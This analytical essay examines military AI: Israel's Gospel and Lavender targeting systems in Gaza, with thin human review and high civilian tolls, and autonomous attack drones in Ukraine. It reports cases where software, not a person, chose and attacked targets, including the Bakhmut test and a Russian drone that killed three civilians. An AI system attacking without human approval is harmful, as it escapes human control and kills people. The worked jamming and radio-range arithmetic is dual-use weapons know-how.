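One of the Israeli army's AI systems, the Gospel (*Habsora* in Hebrew), recommends places to strike. In 2023 the army said that it used the Gospel to produce targets quickly. According to Brumfiel's (2023) NPR report, *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza*, other programs gather and sort intelligence, probably including phone messages, satellite images and drone footage. The Gospel then recommends a target to an analyst, who decides whether to pass it on to the air force, the navy or troops on the ground. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said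 analysts had at times produced 50 targets a year in Gaza, while the new system produced 100 a day in the 2021 war.

A study of that war by an American institute found that the army had trained the software with examples of targets but had kept no records of the candidates its analysts rejected. The software therefore had little evidence of what an innocent building looks like. Brumfiel's source hoped that the army had since fixed this.

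Lavender produced names of people. Abraham (2024) made its existence public in *‘Lavender’*, an investigation for +972 and Local Call that relied on six Israeli intelligence officers. They described the process as follows.

1. The software took in surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents.
2. It compared them with known members of Hamas and Islamic Jihad. A book by the commander of Unit 8200, the army's signals intelligence branch, gives examples of suspicious traits for such a system, including sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant and changing phones often.
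3. It gave almost everyone a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant.
4. Officers set a threshold, and everyone above it became a potential target. At its peak the list held about 37,000 people.
5. An officer checked that the person was a man, usually by listening to a voice, since the armed groups have no women in their ranks.
6. Tracking programs, one of them called "Where's Daddy?", alerted officers when the man entered his family's home.
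7. An officer compared the expected civilian deaths with the limit and cleared the strike. Against junior fighters the army usually used unguided bombs, to save the expensive ones.

One senior officer told Abraham that he spent about 20 seconds on each name, processed dozens a day and added nothing "apart from being a stamp of approval". Sources told the Guardian that in previous wars several people discussed each individual target and a legal adviser signed it off, according to Arab News' *Israeli AI used to identify 37,000 targets in Gaza*.

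About two weeks into the war, staff reportedly checked a random sample of several hundred names by hand and found that 90 per cent had links to Hamas, an error rate of about 10 per cent. The army then let officers adopt the lists without examining the evidence behind each name. If that error rate held across the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people on it had no such link.

The true error rate may have been higher. The sample tested whether people were affiliated with Hamas, a broader category than fighters. One source said that the training data included employees of Hamas's Internal Security Ministry and civil defence workers, which would make the software more likely to pick out civilians. The senior officer said that on days with too few targets, he and his colleagues attacked people with lower scores, and at times the list filled with police and civil defence staff. The error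 rate in a sample taken at one threshold cannot be assumed to hold at a lower one.

The check on a target's sex could catch only some of these errors. According to the same officer, most mistakes happened because a Hamas member had given his phone to a son, a brother or another man, who would pass the check. "Automation bias" hardly describes this, because the procedure did not require officers to make their own judgement.

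### The army's answer

The army rejects this account. In a statement published by The Guardian as *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), it called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people officers may attack. The army said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently, that commanders weigh expected harm against military advantage for each strike, and that it has no policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

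Much of the army's account is compatible with what the officers said. The army described its directives, and the officers described what their units did, so a rule requiring an independent check may have existed while officers spent 20 seconds on it, which would be hollowing out. But the army also denied using any AI system that tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist, and the evidence is against this denial. Abraham obtained footage of a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University in which the head of Unit 8200's AI centre described software that ranked people by their likeness to known militants. He said it had found commanders of Hamas missile squads in 2021. He also said that people make the final decisions.

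Kingsley's team found that practice varied. Some officers confirmed a man as a militant only after they had heard him speak about his role in Hamas's military wing. Three officers said that in other units a listing in Lavender was enough. The army told the Times that superiors would have overruled any analyst who relied on Lavender alone. It seems that some units used the short check and others didn't, and nobody outside the army knows how many strikes followed it. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* concludes that the army used these tools more for speed than for accuracy, but warns that outsiders can't settle the claims without access to the systems.

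Human Rights Watch (2024) examined four digital tools and found that they rely on faulty data and inexact approximations. A careful reviewer with the same data might not notice these flaws, so the criticism doesn't depend on how long officers took to review targets.

### How many reviewers the pace required

The number of reviewers an army needs is the number of targets per day times the minutes per review, divided by the minutes each reviewer can work in a day. Suppose a reviewer works ten hours a day and a proper check takes one hour, roughly the time officers needed to trace the phones in a building. Ten reviewers could then check 100 targets a day, close to the 103 to 122 a day that Israel struck in the 2014 war. If the number of targets grows much faster than the number of reviewers, the time available for each check falls sharply.

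| Targets per day | Reviewers needed at one hour each | Time per target with only ten reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 1 hour |
| 430 | 43 | 14 minutes |
| 1,200 | 120 | 5 minutes |
| 18,000 | 1,800 | 20 seconds |

The army struck 15,000 targets in the first 35 days, about 430 a day. One of Abraham's sources said he added about 1,200 names to the tracking system in a single day, on his own initiative, because the number of attacks had dropped. Ten people could review all 37,000 names in about two days at 20 seconds each, but would need more than a year at an hour each.

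But the army had far more than ten people. Kochavi said its targeting division alone had hundreds of officers and soldiers. If 300 of them had spent an hour on each of the 37,000 names, they would have finished in about 12 days. They had other work, many would have needed good Arabic, and names and phones kept changing, so the work would have taken longer. Still, a shortage of staff does not by itself explain a 20-second check. One source told Abraham the checks were short because a junior militant was not worth an officer's time.

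The software was much harder to replace in producing targets. Tal Mimran, a law lecturer who has worked on targeting for the Israeli government, told Brumfiel that 20 officers might produce 50 to 100 targets in 300 days, or one target for every 60 to 120 days of an officer's work. At that rate, producing 430 targets a day would take at least 26,000 officers. The army could not have found targets that fast by hand, but it could have taken longer to check them.

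### Did the software loosen the rules?

The order of events suggests that Lavender did not cause Israel to loosen its strike rules. The 20-civilian limit dates from the first afternoon of the war, and by Abraham's account the army approved automatic use of Lavender's lists about two weeks later. By the fourteenth day, Gaza's count of the dead included about 1,900 children and 1,000 women. About half of the 2,687 targets in the first five days were what the army calls "power targets", mainly high-rises and public buildings. Sources told +972 that the army bombed these to put pressure on Hamas through the population, while Tishler said each attack had a legitimate military target. Under loose enough rules, the army could kill thousands of people before its officers relied on Lavender.

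The policy allowed more strikes, and the software supplied targets for them. Two days into the war, Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why the air force had struck only 1,500 targets and not 5,000. The chief of staff, Herzi Halevi, replied that the army did not have 5,000 approved targets. Netanyahu said he didn't care about targets and told him to bring down buildings. Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, takes this exchange from the newspaper Yedioth Ahronoth and argues that AI gave leaders the means to carry out what they intended. In 2014 and 2021, by contrast, the air force had run out of worthwhile targets within weeks, sources told +972.

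Ben Daniel goes further and says that killing on this scale would have been impossible without these tools. That is harder to show, since Netanyahu was asking for bombing that didn't require targets. His argument that the software produced the file each strike needed to pass legal review is more persuasive. Officers had to justify each strike to get it through review, and the software could supply justifications much faster than people could.

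In the 2014 war, about 2,250 Palestinians died in 51 days, by the UN's count, and Israel struck between 5,266 and 6,231 targets. In the first 35 days of the new war, about 11,100 died. Deaths per day rose about sevenfold, as strikes per day rose about fourfold and deaths per target roughly doubled. In Afghanistan after 2017, looser American rules had raised only the number of strikes. The Gaza ratios are approximate because the figures include people ground troops killed, and some of the high-rises struck were empty. A higher limit on civilian deaths also affects both the number of strikes and the deaths per target, because it lets through strikes that officers would otherwise have refused.

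The check on targets' identities was vital to wrongly listed men and their families, but thinning it mattered less to the death toll than its notoriety suggests. Most of the deaths depended on the limit on bystanders killed per strike. In a hypothetical 1,000 strikes on men from the list, with ten bystanders killed in each and one man in ten wrongly listed, 10,000 bystanders and 100 wrongly listed men would die. Perfect identification would save 1,100 people, or about 11 per cent of the civilian dead. Halving the number of bystanders killed in each strike would save 5,000.

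The software did let officers loosen one safety limit, the score at which a person became a target, and they lowered it on slow days. They needed no order from the high command to do this, and the official limit of 20 did not change. The officer who added 1,200 names said that in retrospect it seemed a serious decision and that senior levels had not made it.

### Counting the dead

Airwars recorded 136 strikes that each killed at least 15 people in October 2023 alone, almost five times as many as in any comparable period it had documented anywhere. The deadliest strikes followed decisions above the 20-civilian level. Four officers told the Times that senior generals or politicians occasionally approved strikes on Hamas leaders that would endanger more than 100 civilians. One such strike, on 31 October, targeted Ibrahim Biari, a commander in the Jabalia refugee camp. According to Airwars'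 *Israel Loosened Its Rules to Bomb Hamas Fighters, Killing Many More Civilians*, it killed at least 126 civilians, 68 of them children, and between 12 and 24 fighters. Lattimer (2023), in *Assessing Israel’s Approach to Proportionality in the Conduct of Hostilities in Gaza*, concludes from that strike that Israel tolerated several times as many civilian deaths as the United States did against the Islamic State.

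Deaths were concentrated within families, which fits the officers' account of bombing homes. In the first month, more than half of the dead, 6,120 people, came from 1,340 families, according to UN figures that Abraham cites. By 11 November, at least 312 families had lost ten or more members, compared with 20 in the whole 2014 war.

Gaza's health ministry had counted more than 72,000 dead by February 2026. Israeli officials long disputed its figures, but in January 2026 they reportedly accepted a total of around 70,000. The ministry does not separate civilians from fighters, and the dispute is now about how many of the dead were civilians.

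- In November 2023 Gaza's authorities reported 14,800 dead, while the army estimated that it had killed between 1,000 and 3,000 fighters. That makes fighters between 7 and 20 per cent, though some bodies lay in rubble and tunnels where nobody had counted them.
- In January 2025 the army put dead fighters at nearly 20,000, when the ministry's total was about 47,000. That is roughly four in ten.
- In August 2025 the Guardian, +972 and Local Call reported that an Israeli intelligence database had listed some 8,900 named fighters as dead or probably dead that May, out of about 53,000 deaths. That is about one in six. The army said the figures were wrong.

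The database counted only fighters whom analysts could name, so its total is a minimum. The army's public totals may include men whom officers called fighters because a strike had killed them. Women and children made up about two thirds of the dead in the first weeks, by the local authorities' count, and a little over half of the identified dead in a UN list from May 2024. Most of the women and children were certainly not fighters, and neither were many of the men, so civilians are the majority of the dead under every plausible reading of the figures.

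### What held, and what came back

Two layers of approval remained, at least formally. Strikes above the limit still went to senior commanders, and the most dangerous ones to senior generals or politicians. No account describes how often they refused. Lawyers also remained involved, often as members of the groups that reviewed strikes. But an officer from a target operations room told Abraham that the army's international law department had given "sweeping approval" for the high limit instead of weighing each case. The army says that it assesses every strike individually. If the officer is right, the lawyers approved a general limit, although proportionality requires a judgement about each target.

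Abraham's senior source said that after the first week the limit on civilian deaths per strike on a junior target dropped from 15 to five, which made attacks very difficult because officers could not bomb a house when the whole family was home. The source said the army then raised the limit again. The Times found no such drop in the dated orders it reviewed, so the lower limit may have applied only to some units. If the drop happened, it is the clearest case in Gaza of a rule that stopped strikes, and it lasted until the people it frustrated got it changed.

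The tightening in November and January lasted longer. Israel acted amid a global outcry and while running short of munitions. It had fired nearly 30,000 in seven weeks, and bomb guidance kits were scarce. Monthly use fell from nearly 15,000 munitions in the first two months to under 2,500 between February and May 2024. Nobody outside the high command can say how much the new rules caused that fall and how much they resulted from it. Even under the tighter rules, mid-ranking officers could approve most strikes that endangered up to ten civilians, a number that had been rare before the war.

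Public anger had restrained the army before. In 2002 a one-ton bomb aimed at the head of Hamas's military wing, Salah Shehade, also killed his wife, his daughter and 14 other civilians, 11 of them children, and caused an uproar in Israel and abroad. The next year Hamas's leaders, including Shehade's successor, Mohammed Deif, gathered in one building. The army used a quarter-ton bomb to spare the neighbours, and the leaders escaped, which was a serious military loss. In July 2024 Israel attacked Deif again, in a crowded area where displaced people had fled, and Airwars counted at least 55 civilians killed.

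### Investigations since

The army says it examines exceptional incidents. In August 2026 it announced criminal investigations into the 2024 killing of a young girl, Hind Rajab, and her relatives, and the 2025 killing of 15 paramedics, according to ABC News' *IDF launching criminal investigations into 2 attacks on Palestinians* (2026). Both cases appear to involve ground troops rather than bombing from target lists. By then, the army's fact-finding body had sent about 150 incidents to military prosecutors, who had reached decisions on five. The prosecutors declined to open a criminal inquiry into the 2024 drone strike that killed seven World Central Kitchen charity workers, according to The Irish Times' *Israel opens internal criminal investigation into killings of Hind Rajab* (2026). The army dismissed two officers over that strike, the only ones known to have lost their posts over the air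 campaign by the end of 2024.

New testimony came in September 2026 from *NAZA*, a film named after the army's Hebrew acronym for collateral damage. Abraham and Szor (2026), in *‘NAZA’*, present it as the testimony of people responsible for the strikes. One anonymous witness says that the army approved a strike that risked 500 civilian deaths. The army called this "completely false" and said that nobody could independently verify the man's service or role, according to ynet's *IDF rejects NAZA claim it approved Gaza strike risking 500 civilian deaths* (2026). Grobman (2026), in *NAZA’s allegation of a system*, objects that intelligence staff see only part of the process and that their estimates fed into decisions others made. This is a fair caution about what such witnesses can know of motives, but it does less to answer their evidence about the limits on civilian deaths, which they had to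 apply themselves. In October a veteran spoke of authorising strikes that might kill 300 civilians, according to Common Dreams' *IDF Vets* (2026).

Outside bodies have reached harsher conclusions, though mostly not about software. The International Criminal Court has charged Netanyahu, and South Africa brought a genocide case against Israel at the International Court of Justice. In September 2025 a UN commission of inquiry concluded that Israel had committed genocide. Israel rejects all these accusations. In *„Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system“* (2026), an interview with the German news site netzpolitik.org, Taylor Kate Woodcock and Rainer Rehak discuss an analysis that found the Lavender software violates the law of armed conflict. No court has yet ruled on the system.

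## Human control of drones in Ukraine

Unlike many of the Israeli officers who approved strikes in seconds, the pilot of a small attack drone in Ukraine often cannot take longer to decide, because the enemy cuts the radio link before the drone reaches its target. Ukraine's defence ministry has still promised that a person decides on each strike. Engineers have kept that promise workable by having software steer the drone after a person picks the target. But Ukraine has also tested drones that pick their own targets, and a Russian drone of that kind appears to have killed three civilians in July 2026.

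### Why the link fails near the target

Most small attack drones carry a camera and an explosive charge. The pilot watches the video and steers by radio until the drone hits something. Jamming and terrain both interrupt the link, usually near the end of the flight.

A jammer drowns the pilot's signal in noise. Both signals weaken with the square of the distance, so whether the jammer works depends on how much closer the drone is to the jammer than to the pilot. Suppose a tank carries a jammer with a hundredth of the power of the pilot's transmitter, and the drone stops responding when the two signals reach it at equal strength. That happens when the drone is ten times closer to the tank than to the pilot. If the pilot is 10 kilometres from the tank, the drone stops responding about 900 metres from the tank. At 100 kilometres an hour, it would take another 33 seconds to reach the tank's position,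 and a tank moving at 30 kilometres an hour travels about 270 metres in that time.

Radio waves travel in nearly straight lines, so the curve of the Earth blocks the signal to a low-flying drone. Over flat country, the maximum range in kilometres is roughly 4.1 × (√h₁ + √h₂), where h₁ and h₂ are the heights of the antenna and the drone in metres. With a 10-metre antenna, a pilot can control a drone flying at 100 metres from up to about 54 kilometres away. At 2 metres, the limit is about 19 kilometres, and hills and trees shorten it further. The Gaze's *AI Targeting Systems Boost Accuracy of Ukrainian Frontline Drones* cites a pilot who hit what looked like a Russian tank some 20 kilometres away and thought he would probably have missed without AI.

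Some drones trail a fibre-optic cable, which no jammer can block, but the cable adds weight and can snag. Others use terminal guidance. The pilot marks the target while the link still works, and software then keeps the target in the camera's view and steers towards it.

*Ukranian Drones*, a 2025 report from the front, describes one such attack on a building that Russian troops were using. A pilot called Lipa switched control of a Bumblebee drone to its software. The drone lost its link on the way down, carried on and exploded against an outside wall. Nobody knew whether the blast had hurt any soldiers. Drones with human pilots had previously missed the same building.

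A person still decides whether to attack, but does so earlier, about half a minute before the drone hits in the tank example. If the crew climb out with their hands up in that time, or a civilian car pulls alongside, nobody can call off the attack.

### From steering to choosing

Software can take over more of the attack in steps.

| Step | What the person decides | What the software does | Where it stood in late 2026 |
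|---|---|---|---|
| Remote piloting | The target, and every movement until impact | Little | Both armies use it on a huge scale |
| Terminal guidance | The target, before the last stretch | Tracks the target and steers | Both armies use it widely |
| Target recognition | Whether to attack an object the software has marked | Searches the camera picture for military objects | Ukrainian units use it, with uneven results |
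| Search and attack without approval | The area and the moment of launch | Finds, chooses and attacks | Ukraine reportedly tested it near Bakhmut around mid-2024 and in Crimea by July 2026. Russia has tested it at Zaporizhzhia since May 2026, according to Ukraine |

Officials have announced more drone autonomy than armies have fielded. *Smart weapons*, by the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, states the aim of equipping every front-line drone with computer vision and AI. Mykhailo Fedorov, defence minister from January to July 2026, predicted that autonomous drones would one day fight each other.

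Every step after the first can use much the same hardware. Ukrainian companies sell small modules, each a chip with software and sometimes a camera, that fit many types of drone, according to *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, an early 2025 study by the Washington think tank CSIS. A drone that follows the pilot's target may therefore need only a software update to pick its own.

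A person's part in the decision can also shrink within a single step, such as approving a target. CSIS found that the distance at which software recognised targets had grown from 300 metres to about one kilometre in combat and two kilometres in good conditions. On a wide-angle camera with 1,280 pixels across 120 degrees, a 7-metre tank is about 14 pixels wide at 300 metres and only four at a kilometre. A better lens helps, but many drones are too cheap to carry one. In an October 2026 Radio Svoboda report on how Ukraine's army uses AI, one speaker praises the AI for spotting a target from a kilometre away and putting a box on it when you may not even see it. A pilot who approves a box around something they can't make out has little basis for rejecting the target, much like the Patriot crew in 2003.

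### What Ukraine has promised

In September 2026, Ukraine's Ministry of Defence wrote in *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones* that AI makes strikes more effective, "but a human still makes the decision to carry out a strike". The ministry presents this as part of the ethical principles it follows with Brave1, the government's defence technology cluster. Because this is a national policy, the ministry could change it by issuing another statement.

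The promise does not define what counts as a decision. CSIS found in early 2025 that Ukraine had no formal definition, in law or policy, of autonomy or of an autonomous weapon, and that Ukrainians often used "autonomous" for any unmanned machine. American policy defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. By that definition, a drone with terminal guidance is not an autonomous weapon, because a person selected the target. Without a definition, a Ukrainian official could say that a human made the decision whether a pilot picked out a vehicle, a pilot approved a box on a screen, or an officer drew an area on a map. The army could move from the first of these practices to the last by reinterpreting the promise, without rewording it.

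The trials the ministry was announcing show how hard it can be to tell whether a person controls the choice of target. Seven companies took part. Each drone had to fly 2 kilometres, detect and lock on to a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away, and hit it while the pilot's hands were off the controls. Six companies passed by hitting the target in at least two of three attempts, and the ministry recommended their systems for purchase. In its description, the ministry didn't say whether or when the pilot approved the target. The Ukrainian news site Holovne v Ukraini reported the trials on 9 September under a headline about AI drones that find and destroy targets by themselves.

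Because the scenario had only one vehicle to find, the trials tested whether a system could hit a target but not whether it could tell an armoured car from a farmer's truck. The pass mark of at least two hits in three attempts was also low, since a system that hits half the time would pass half the time.

Reports describe a stricter rule behind the ministry's promise, but they differ on what it bans. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) refers to a ban on fully autonomous targeting at the final stage. According to dev.ua, a Ukrainian technology site, the government reportedly forbids AI at the final stage only against enemy personnel. A complete ban on AI at that stage can't be in force, because the ministry is buying terminal guidance. The narrower version also fits *Enter the killer robots*, a New York Times profile from May 2026, in which Fedorov's aides told Kramer that the technology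 focused mostly on recognising equipment, not soldiers. None of these accounts quotes the rule, so outsiders can't tell whether it covers a truck with a driver inside.

### How much the software has gained

AI guidance spread quickly after a slow start. *Understanding the Military AI Ecosystem of Ukraine* (Bondar, 2024) described military AI as experimental and overwhelmingly limited to supporting roles. That year Ukraine began buying 10,000 drones with AI, about half of one per cent of the nearly two million it built. In June 2025, the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* found that neither Ukraine nor Russia was fielding AI drones at scale, according to Business Insider's *Ukraine says the drones that hit Russian aircraft used AI*. By September 2026, the ministry reported, successful strikes with AI guidance had risen tenfold since the start of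 the year, and units were using more than 70 different AI systems.

The ministry did not publish the number of strikes behind "tenfold", so the rise may have started from a small base. The figure also includes only successful strikes, so using more drones with AI would raise it even if each drone performed no better.

Estimates suggest that autonomous navigation greatly raises a drone's success rate, but they disagree on how much. CSIS put the rate at 10 to 20 per cent without it and 70 to 80 per cent with it. Kirichenko (2025), for the US Army War College, gave a rise from 30–50 per cent to around 80. The estimates differ mainly in the rate without autonomous navigation, which depends heavily on the pilot's skill and local jamming. CSIS also said that units often needed one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine, which is roughly what its success rates imply.

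Most of this gain is possible without breaking the promise. Terminal guidance solves the problem of the lost link while a person still chooses the target, so it has probably relieved some of the pressure to remove that person. Full autonomy would further save manpower. A pilot who flies one drone at a time on ten-minute flights can make at most six attacks an hour, while someone who launches ten self-directed drones every ten minutes could start 60. Longer flights without a link would also let pilots work farther from the Russian units that hunt them near the front. These advantages would strongly tempt an army short of soldiers even if jamming stopped.

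The pace of the campaign adds to the pressure on human control. Small Wars Journal's *Ukraine Bets on AI* (2026) quotes Danylo Tsvok, who leads the defence ministry's AI centre: "We need to be faster than the enemy in decision-making".

### The test near Bakhmut

New Scientist's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (10 June 2026) disclosed a test from about two years earlier, citing Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone manufacturer. He said ten quadcopters flew 3 to 5 kilometres towards Russian positions near Bakhmut in about ten minutes, then switched to a "Terminator mode" in which software searched for targets and attacked without human approval. Dev.ua quotes Kokhanovskyy as saying, "Whatever is found there, in this particular area, will be dead".

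Small Wars Journal's June summary reports that two Russian soldiers were killed and calls the test a one-off, while dev.ua mentions several soldiers and a truck. Kyiv has not confirmed the test and is unlikely to, according to Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026). Kokhanovskyy has an interest in the story because he develops autonomous weapons and wants Ukraine to relax its rules. His account is plausible, since it is specific and puts his own customer in an awkward position, but he is the only source for it.

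If it is accurate, the test broke the promise in its ordinary meaning, because a person chose the area and the moment but the software chose whom to kill. Such a drone resembles a landmine that flies to its victim, and the comparison has some weight in Ukraine, which suspended its own landmine ban a year after the test. Soldiers may also try to surrender to a drone. The CSIS study opens with a Russian soldier who recalled seeing only drones until he gave himself up. Attacking a soldier who is surrendering is a war crime, so a drone that attacks whatever it finds has to recognise raised hands.

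Roman Svitan, a Ukrainian flight instructor, told Komersant Ukrainian that "Terminator" is not a type of drone but software that starts when communication is lost. Kokhanovskyy instead described drones that switched over after a planned flight. In Svitan's version, Russian jamming determines when human control ends. If a commitment to human control made an exception for jamming, the exception would apply almost everywhere on a front where jamming is constant.

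The army kept the test out of the news for about two years. In the earlier repeated-game example, a patient army gained by cheating if it could hide the breach for seven rounds. Secrecy also misled experts. In the April 2026 Euromaidan Press article *Killer robots don't exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, more than a dozen developers, soldiers and analysts supported the title's view.

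Fedorov, a more senior witness, described newer tests two weeks after President Zelensky dismissed him in mid-July. He told Kramer (2026), in *Political Turmoil Will Not Derail Killer Robot Program, Ousted Minister Says*, that Ukraine had used a drone that chooses its own targets, with no radio connection to a pilot, in strikes on occupied Crimea, but had not put it into mass production. Nobody had reported deaths from those strikes by late August. Fedorov had run the ministry during the tests, so his account is better evidence than Kokhanovskyy's. Six weeks later the ministry repeated that a human still decides.

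### Three deaths in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 Russian drones attacked a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, a city near the southern front, killing Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men, Oleksiy Svirin and Roman Karpiy. The drones were Molniyas, a cheap fixed-wing type. Meduza's *A fully autonomous Russian AI drone run by an Nvidia minicomputer* (2026), which summarises a New York Times investigation, gives the Ukrainian experts' reasons for concluding that nobody was controlling the drones.

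- The drones had cameras but no antennas, and none of the group of about six was transmitting.
- Each carried an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a minicomputer that sells for a few hundred dollars.
- The computer held images of the terrain, which the drone could compare with its camera picture to stay on course.
- Its code listed the kinds of target that the software could recognise and attack.

Investigators could read the drone's code because it was not encrypted (Katola, 2026, *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three*). Nvidia does not sell the computer in Russia, but buyers can find it on resale markets (Ruberry, 2026, *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*).

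All of the technical findings come from one side in the war. The American reporters examined two similar wrecks, but the wreck of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in their article. The missing antenna is strong evidence that nobody steered after launch. A drone could also fly blind to a fixed point, however, so the conclusion that software chose the target depends on the code. CNN Brasil's *Drone russo guiado por IA mata três civis em ataque na Ucrânia* (2026) reports that the drone hit a wall and exploded before it reached its target, so the crash can't show whether the software chose that target.

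The experts think an operator programmed the drones to fly to a particular place, such as a petrol station, where the software would look for targets such as propane tanks. If so, a person chose to attack a petrol station in a city, which would satisfy Ukraine's own rule on a loose reading of "a human decides on the strike". A pilot watching live video might have seen people and turned away, but only if the pilot wanted to spare them. In 2025 a UN commission found that Russian forces around Kherson had committed murder with drones whose pilots could see their civilian victims on video.

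Accounts differ on how far Russia has moved to autonomous drones. Serhii Beskrestnov, a radio expert known as Flash who was then advising Ukraine's defence ministry, said on 3 July that Russia had begun using the autonomous Molniya on a mass scale at Zaporizhzhia, DSnews reported. Ukraine has described the same attacks as tests that began in May. Both could be true if Russia is testing the drones in large numbers. Elsewhere, Russian operators still picked the target and the drone then pursued it, Kateryna Stepanenko of the Institute for the Study of War told Euromaidan Press in April.

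Small Wars Journal warned in August that autonomous attacks leave no operator logs or video, which makes violations easier to deny. Unexploded drones in Zaporizhzhia supplied some of the missing evidence, but future wrecks may be less useful if Russia encrypts its software. CSIS found that Ukraine already encrypts its own to stop Russia from copying it, so an inspector would learn less from a Ukrainian wreck than from the Russian ones.

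### Interceptors, where seconds count

The argument for letting software decide is strongest in air defence. Ukraine increasingly sends small drones to ram or blow up Russian attack drones in flight. A propeller-driven attack drone flies at about 180 kilometres an hour. An interceptor chasing it at 300 kilometres an hour closes the last kilometre in about 30 seconds, which is enough time for a person to check the target and approve the attack. If the target has a jet engine and flies at 400 kilometres an hour, the interceptor can't catch it from behind. It has to meet the target head-on, and closes the last kilometre in about five seconds.

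Ukraine now shoots down 80 per cent of Russia's jet-powered drones, the commander-in-chief, Mykhailo Drapatyi, told reporters in December 2026 (Fenbert, 2026, *Ukraine now shooting down 80% of Russia's jet-powered drones, Drapatyi says*). He called the remaining 20 per cent "a bloody awful situation for us". Fedorov's strategy set a goal of intercepting at least 95 per cent of all incoming drones and missiles. For jet-powered drones, that would mean cutting the share that gets through from 20 per cent to 5 per cent or less.

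Both armies already have interceptors that lock on to a target and pursue it. Kokhanovskyy is building a battery of 64 interceptors that would need a person only for the final decision to attack. One person spending five seconds on each of 64 targets would take more than five minutes, and a jet-powered drone covers about 36 kilometres in that time. The battery would therefore need several people to approve attacks, or one person approving them in groups, which would make the check a formality.

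A mistake when intercepting drones usually does less harm than a mistake when attacking targets on the ground. Drones have nobody on board, and Ukraine has kept its sky closed to civilian flights since February 2022. The danger is to friendly aircraft, such as those shot down by Patriot batteries in 2003, and to people under the falling wreckage. A limit that let software engage drones but not anything that might carry a person would give up little safety. It would also be easier to state than most exceptions, though the software would have to recognise crewed aircraft reliably.

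Practices from air defense could spread to ground attacks. Interceptors and ground-attack drones use related software, some of the same companies make both, and crews used to approving interceptions in groups may start approving ground attacks the same way.

### Why people still choose most targets

In most of the fighting, Ukraine has kept its promise of human control over drones. That may be because people still choose targets better than software does, or because officials value human control. If the limit depends on weak software, it will fade as the software improves, but it may last if officials value it.

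The technical explanation has more direct evidence. CSIS concluded in early 2025 that full autonomy was absent mainly because the technology, AI in particular, was not good enough. An officer in Ukraine's drone forces told Euromaidan Press that AI-assisted drones regularly missed targets that sharp-eyed pilots could spot. Snow can confuse a model trained on too few examples of it, and Russia has repainted aircraft and laid tyres on them to mislead image recognition. *Без GPS і постійного зв’язку*, published by the news agency УНН in September 2026, reported that AI still could not fully replace the operator.

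Merlin Hipp, whose German company Lancelot Systems trains software to identify targets, told Euromaidan Press that it recognised Russian targets with more than 80 per cent certainty and that he expected the next version to match the best pilots. At 80 per cent accuracy, 20 attacks in every 100 could be aimed at the wrong object. Ukrainian soldiers fight close to Russian ones and sometimes use the same Soviet-designed vehicles, so their commanders have reason to keep a pilot involved to protect their own troops, whatever they think of the ethics.

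Some officials' stated ambitions also suggest that they see the limit as temporary. Fedorov told Kramer in May that "autonomous weapons are the new nuclear weapons" and would protect the countries that have them. The Ukrainian Ministry of Defence's *AI-driven army* describes a future force in which AI optimises "target engagement at every level".

There is some evidence that the promise also restrains people. Kokhanovskyy wants the rules changed, and manufacturers seldom lobby against rules that don't limit them. He says the Bakhmut test worked, but the army did not repeat it on a large scale. Officers told CSIS that their long-term plan was to automate almost everything except the decision to engage, which they meant to leave with people even after the technology matured. The ministry also repeated its promise two months after the Zaporizhzhia deaths, when it could have cited Russia's example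 as a reason to drop it. Part of the explanation may be that Ukraine needs weapons and money from countries that care about human control. If Ukraine is keeping the promise for their sake, it will hold only as long as they care.

Better evidence would separate the explanations.

- Refusals: the ministry turning down a drone that had proved more accurate than pilots, because it chose its own targets, would be strong evidence that officials value the limit.
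- Pilots' decisions: records of how often pilots reject an object that the software has marked, and how often they are right, would show whether the human check still adds anything.
- The rule's date and text: a ban written before mid-2024 would make the Bakhmut test a breach, while a ban written afterwards might be a response to it.
- The order in which autonomy spreads: if only accuracy matters, software will take over wherever recognition is easiest, including against lone soldiers in open fields. If officials care about the people in the target area, it will stay confined to drones and empty equipment even when it can recognise soldiers well.

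Autonomy has so far advanced furthest against aerial targets, which are easy to recognise and carry no people, so its spread is consistent with both explanations.

Statements have shifted toward greater autonomy since early 2025, when CSIS placed decisions to engage "squarely in the human domain". In April 2026 a developer for Ukraine's National Guard, known as Walrus, told Euromaidan Press that both sides already had separate capabilities such as navigation and object recognition but did not use them widely. Walrus expected adoption to grow within 18 months and said the biggest challenge was the full control system that would join them. LB.ua headlined its October interview with Maksym Savanevskyi, communications director of the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law, with the claim that the development could no longer be stopped. Developers have products to sell, so their forecasts deserve caution.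 Still, Fedorov's account of strikes in Crimea suggests that in 2026 the ministry was preparing for the time when software can choose targets well enough. Valeriy Zaluzhnyi, a former top commander, has said that Ukraine must win the race for full autonomy no later than 2027, according to Euromaidan Press. On that timetable, officials will soon have to decide whether they meant their promise of human control to apply once software reaches that point.

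## Attempts in 2026 to set limits on military AI

Ukraine relies on a ministry's promise that a person decides on each strike. In 2026 Americans argued over whether limits on military AI belong in supplier contracts, Pentagon policy or law, while diplomats in Geneva tried to start work on a treaty. A supplier's contract, the easiest of these limits to undo, led to the year's most public fight.

### Anthropic's two prohibitions

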